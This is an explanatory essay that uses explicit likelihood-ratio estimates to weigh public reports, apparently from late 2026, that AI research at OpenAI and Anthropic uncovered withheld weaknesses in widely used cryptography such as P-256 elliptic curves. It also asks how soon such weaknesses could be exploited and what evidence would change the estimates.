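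Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, distinguishes the published attack, which concerns the new standards, from the withheld weaknesses, which concern some of the cryptography in use today. Independent cryptographers have found the published attack impractical, but that is no reason to think the withheld weaknesses are impractical to exploit.

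At least three claims are in play, and they need separate estimates:

- Some widely used cryptography really is weaker than experts believed.
- The weakness affects 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256.
- Somebody will be able to use it against real systems before the end of 2027.

### Is there a real weakness?

Twelve organisations seem to say so: eight technology companies, three US agencies and a British one. But they all depend on what the two AI companies told the US government. Giving each a likelihood ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 4,096 only if their reports were independent.

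The eight companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, only endorsed the government's advice in one short joint statement on 5 December. The copy on OpenAI's website is identical except that OpenAI's name comes first, so the two copies count as one report. The companies had also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the statement doesn't independently confirm what the agencies had said three days earlier.

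Two separate discoveries would be strong evidence, because two teams with different models are unlikely to make the same mathematical mistake. But the joint statement is outsiders' only evidence that the work was separate. It doesn't make clear whether both companies found the same weakness, and without dates, outsiders can't tell whether one team had heard where to look.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery "new" and "valid". He also said that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. The agency's confirmation should count for a good deal if British mathematicians checked the work themselves, but for very little if they were passing on an American conclusion. Whitehouse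 referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

Both companies benefit when people think their models can do original cryptography, but this announcement also exposes them to government restrictions. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for any future work. A company that wanted publicity could have found a less risky way to get it.

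Anthropic's models had already found weaknesses in HAWK and a shortened AES by July, so a prior of 20% seems fair. If the companies and the US government were 30 times as likely to make these statements about a real weakness as about a mistaken one, and Britain's confirmation multiplies the odds by another 1.5, the probability rises to 92%. A more suspicious reader might use 10 instead of 30 and give Britain's confirmation no weight, which gives 71%. A reader who assumes that both governments checked the mathematics thoroughly could use 100 and 3, which gives 99%.

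### Is it elliptic curves?

Most of the public case against the security of elliptic curves began with one reading of one document. The NSA told network operators to list any algorithms outside its two approved sets, and its examples included "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that this wording covers P-256 without naming it. The other examples included systems that mostly use curves of about the same size, but not RSA, the other main public-key method. He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

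Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list and was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so he would have expected to see them "with or without a new attack", which puts the list's likelihood ratio close to 1. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm in each family, so leaving one out needn't mean it is insecure. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 a decade earlier.

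Valsorda's inference soon began to look like established fact. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h describes a "consensus" that P-256 is weaker than people thought, but admits that the public has only hints and secondhand reports. On the same day, Wang (2026) cited Valsorda in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* and wrote that the NSA had announced discoveries affecting elliptic curves, though the NSA had not named any affected system. All these readings of the list belong in one group.

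Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, may add new evidence. He first drew the same conclusion from the list and quoted Valsorda, then added that a "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken. Suppose there is an even chance that the source has inside knowledge. Suppose also that an insider would say this 60% of the time if it were true and 2% if it were false, while someone repeating the current theory would say it 30% of the time either way. The likelihood ratio is then 0.45 divided by 0.16, or about 3. If the source was certainly repeating the theory, the ratio is 1.

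Google's behaviour is harder to explain away. On 3 December, its security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counts about one in four unexpired web certificates under such keys. The replacements can use P-384 or RSA. Google is unlikely to force so much work on so many organisations in just over three months without a reason. But it cites only "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks", and it might be reacting to the NSA's list like everyone else.

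According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the research hadn't broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. If RSA is safe, elliptic curves are a more likely answer. Schneier's source, who also told him that other things were safe for now, may be one of the same two people.

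Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, seems to disagree. In a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he says his company had a briefing and tells readers to assume that "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" needs to move. But a large quantum computer would break both, so he could give this advice even if the new weakness affected only one.

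The next table starts from odds of 1 to 2 that 256-bit curves are affected, given that some weakness is real. The doubtful reader assumes Schneier's source was repeating the theory. The trusting reader assumes there is a 50% chance that the source had inside knowledge, and that nobody spoke to both Schneier and the Financial Times.

| Evidence | Doubtful reader | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's list, and everyone who interpreted it | 1 | 2 |
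| Schneier's source | 1 | 3 |
| Chrome's deadline | 2 | 4 |
| The Financial Times on RSA | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Probability** | **60%** | **95%** |

Both readers think elliptic curves the likeliest answer, but the doubtful one would be unwise to repeat it as news.

### How soon could anyone use it?

A reader who is sure that P-256 is "broken" still knows little about the danger because, as Schneier explains, cryptographers use the word for any algorithm that turns out weaker than expected. Breaking P-256 was supposed to take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be a historic discovery, but it would take 40,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps a second. The same machine would finish an attack that needed 2⁶⁴ steps in 18 seconds. Neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed where between these extremes the new weaknesses fall.

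Both governments and both companies say there is no immediate threat, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They would want to prevent a panic whether or not there was a threat, and "immediate" does not rule out an attack in 2027. The companies also use the statement to argue against slowing legitimate cryptographic research, which would be harder if their own work had put people in danger.

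Their actions suggest more urgency. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish changing their own systems several years from now, but they have moved the deadline to the middle of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. So far this is mostly a promise. Outsiders won't be able to inspect the companies' internal systems, but they will be able to check the websites, because anyone who connects to one can see what cryptography the connection uses.

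Britain's agency has heard about the same discovery and hasn't changed its timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and thought it would remain "the domain of national security", which is more reassuring for bank customers than for diplomats.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that somebody will be able to use the weakness against real systems by the end of 2027. The official reassurances might have a ratio of 0.6, the haste of the companies and Google a ratio of 2, and Britain's unchanged timetable a ratio of 0.5. Together, these ratios lower the probability to 13%. If Britain kept its timetable only because government timetables are slow to change, the last ratio is 1 and the result is 23%. If instead officials would have been much more alarmed about a practical attack, the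 first ratio is 0.3 and the result is 7%, and outsiders have no good grounds for choosing among these three figures.

Valsorda and Hurst disagree about the curves, but most organisations don't have to choose between them, because both say the next step is to move to post-quantum methods, starting with traffic that must stay secret for years. An eavesdropper can record that traffic now and decrypt it later, so even a 7% chance of a practical attack may justify bringing forward work that an organisation had to do anyway.

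### What would change the estimates

NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms. If it retires 256-bit curves well before RSA, elliptic curves would become much more likely. If it retires both on the same schedule, the NSA's list would look more like routine guidance. NIST's statement of 3 December helps little, because it names no algorithm and, as Soghoian notes, seems to cover only Anthropic's published research.

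The companies could prove a good deal without publishing their methods. If they can attack elliptic curves, they could solve an unsolved problem on a smaller curve, and anyone could check the answer. The joint statement contains no hash, but the companies could also publish hashes of their findings, as Anthropic does for software flaws, which would at least create a record of what each company knew in December.

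Independent experts could help most, but as Soghoian understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy, so outsiders can currently infer almost nothing from a well-known cryptographer's silence. Verdicts from a few named academics who had read the findings and could speak freely would be worth more than another dozen endorsements of the official statement.

But independent evidence may become scarcer. According to the Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA's proposed rules would require security clearances for this research and give the agency a "first look" at the results. If two AI companies then announced the same kind of discovery, both announcements would have passed through the NSA, and an outsider would have even more reason to count them as one.
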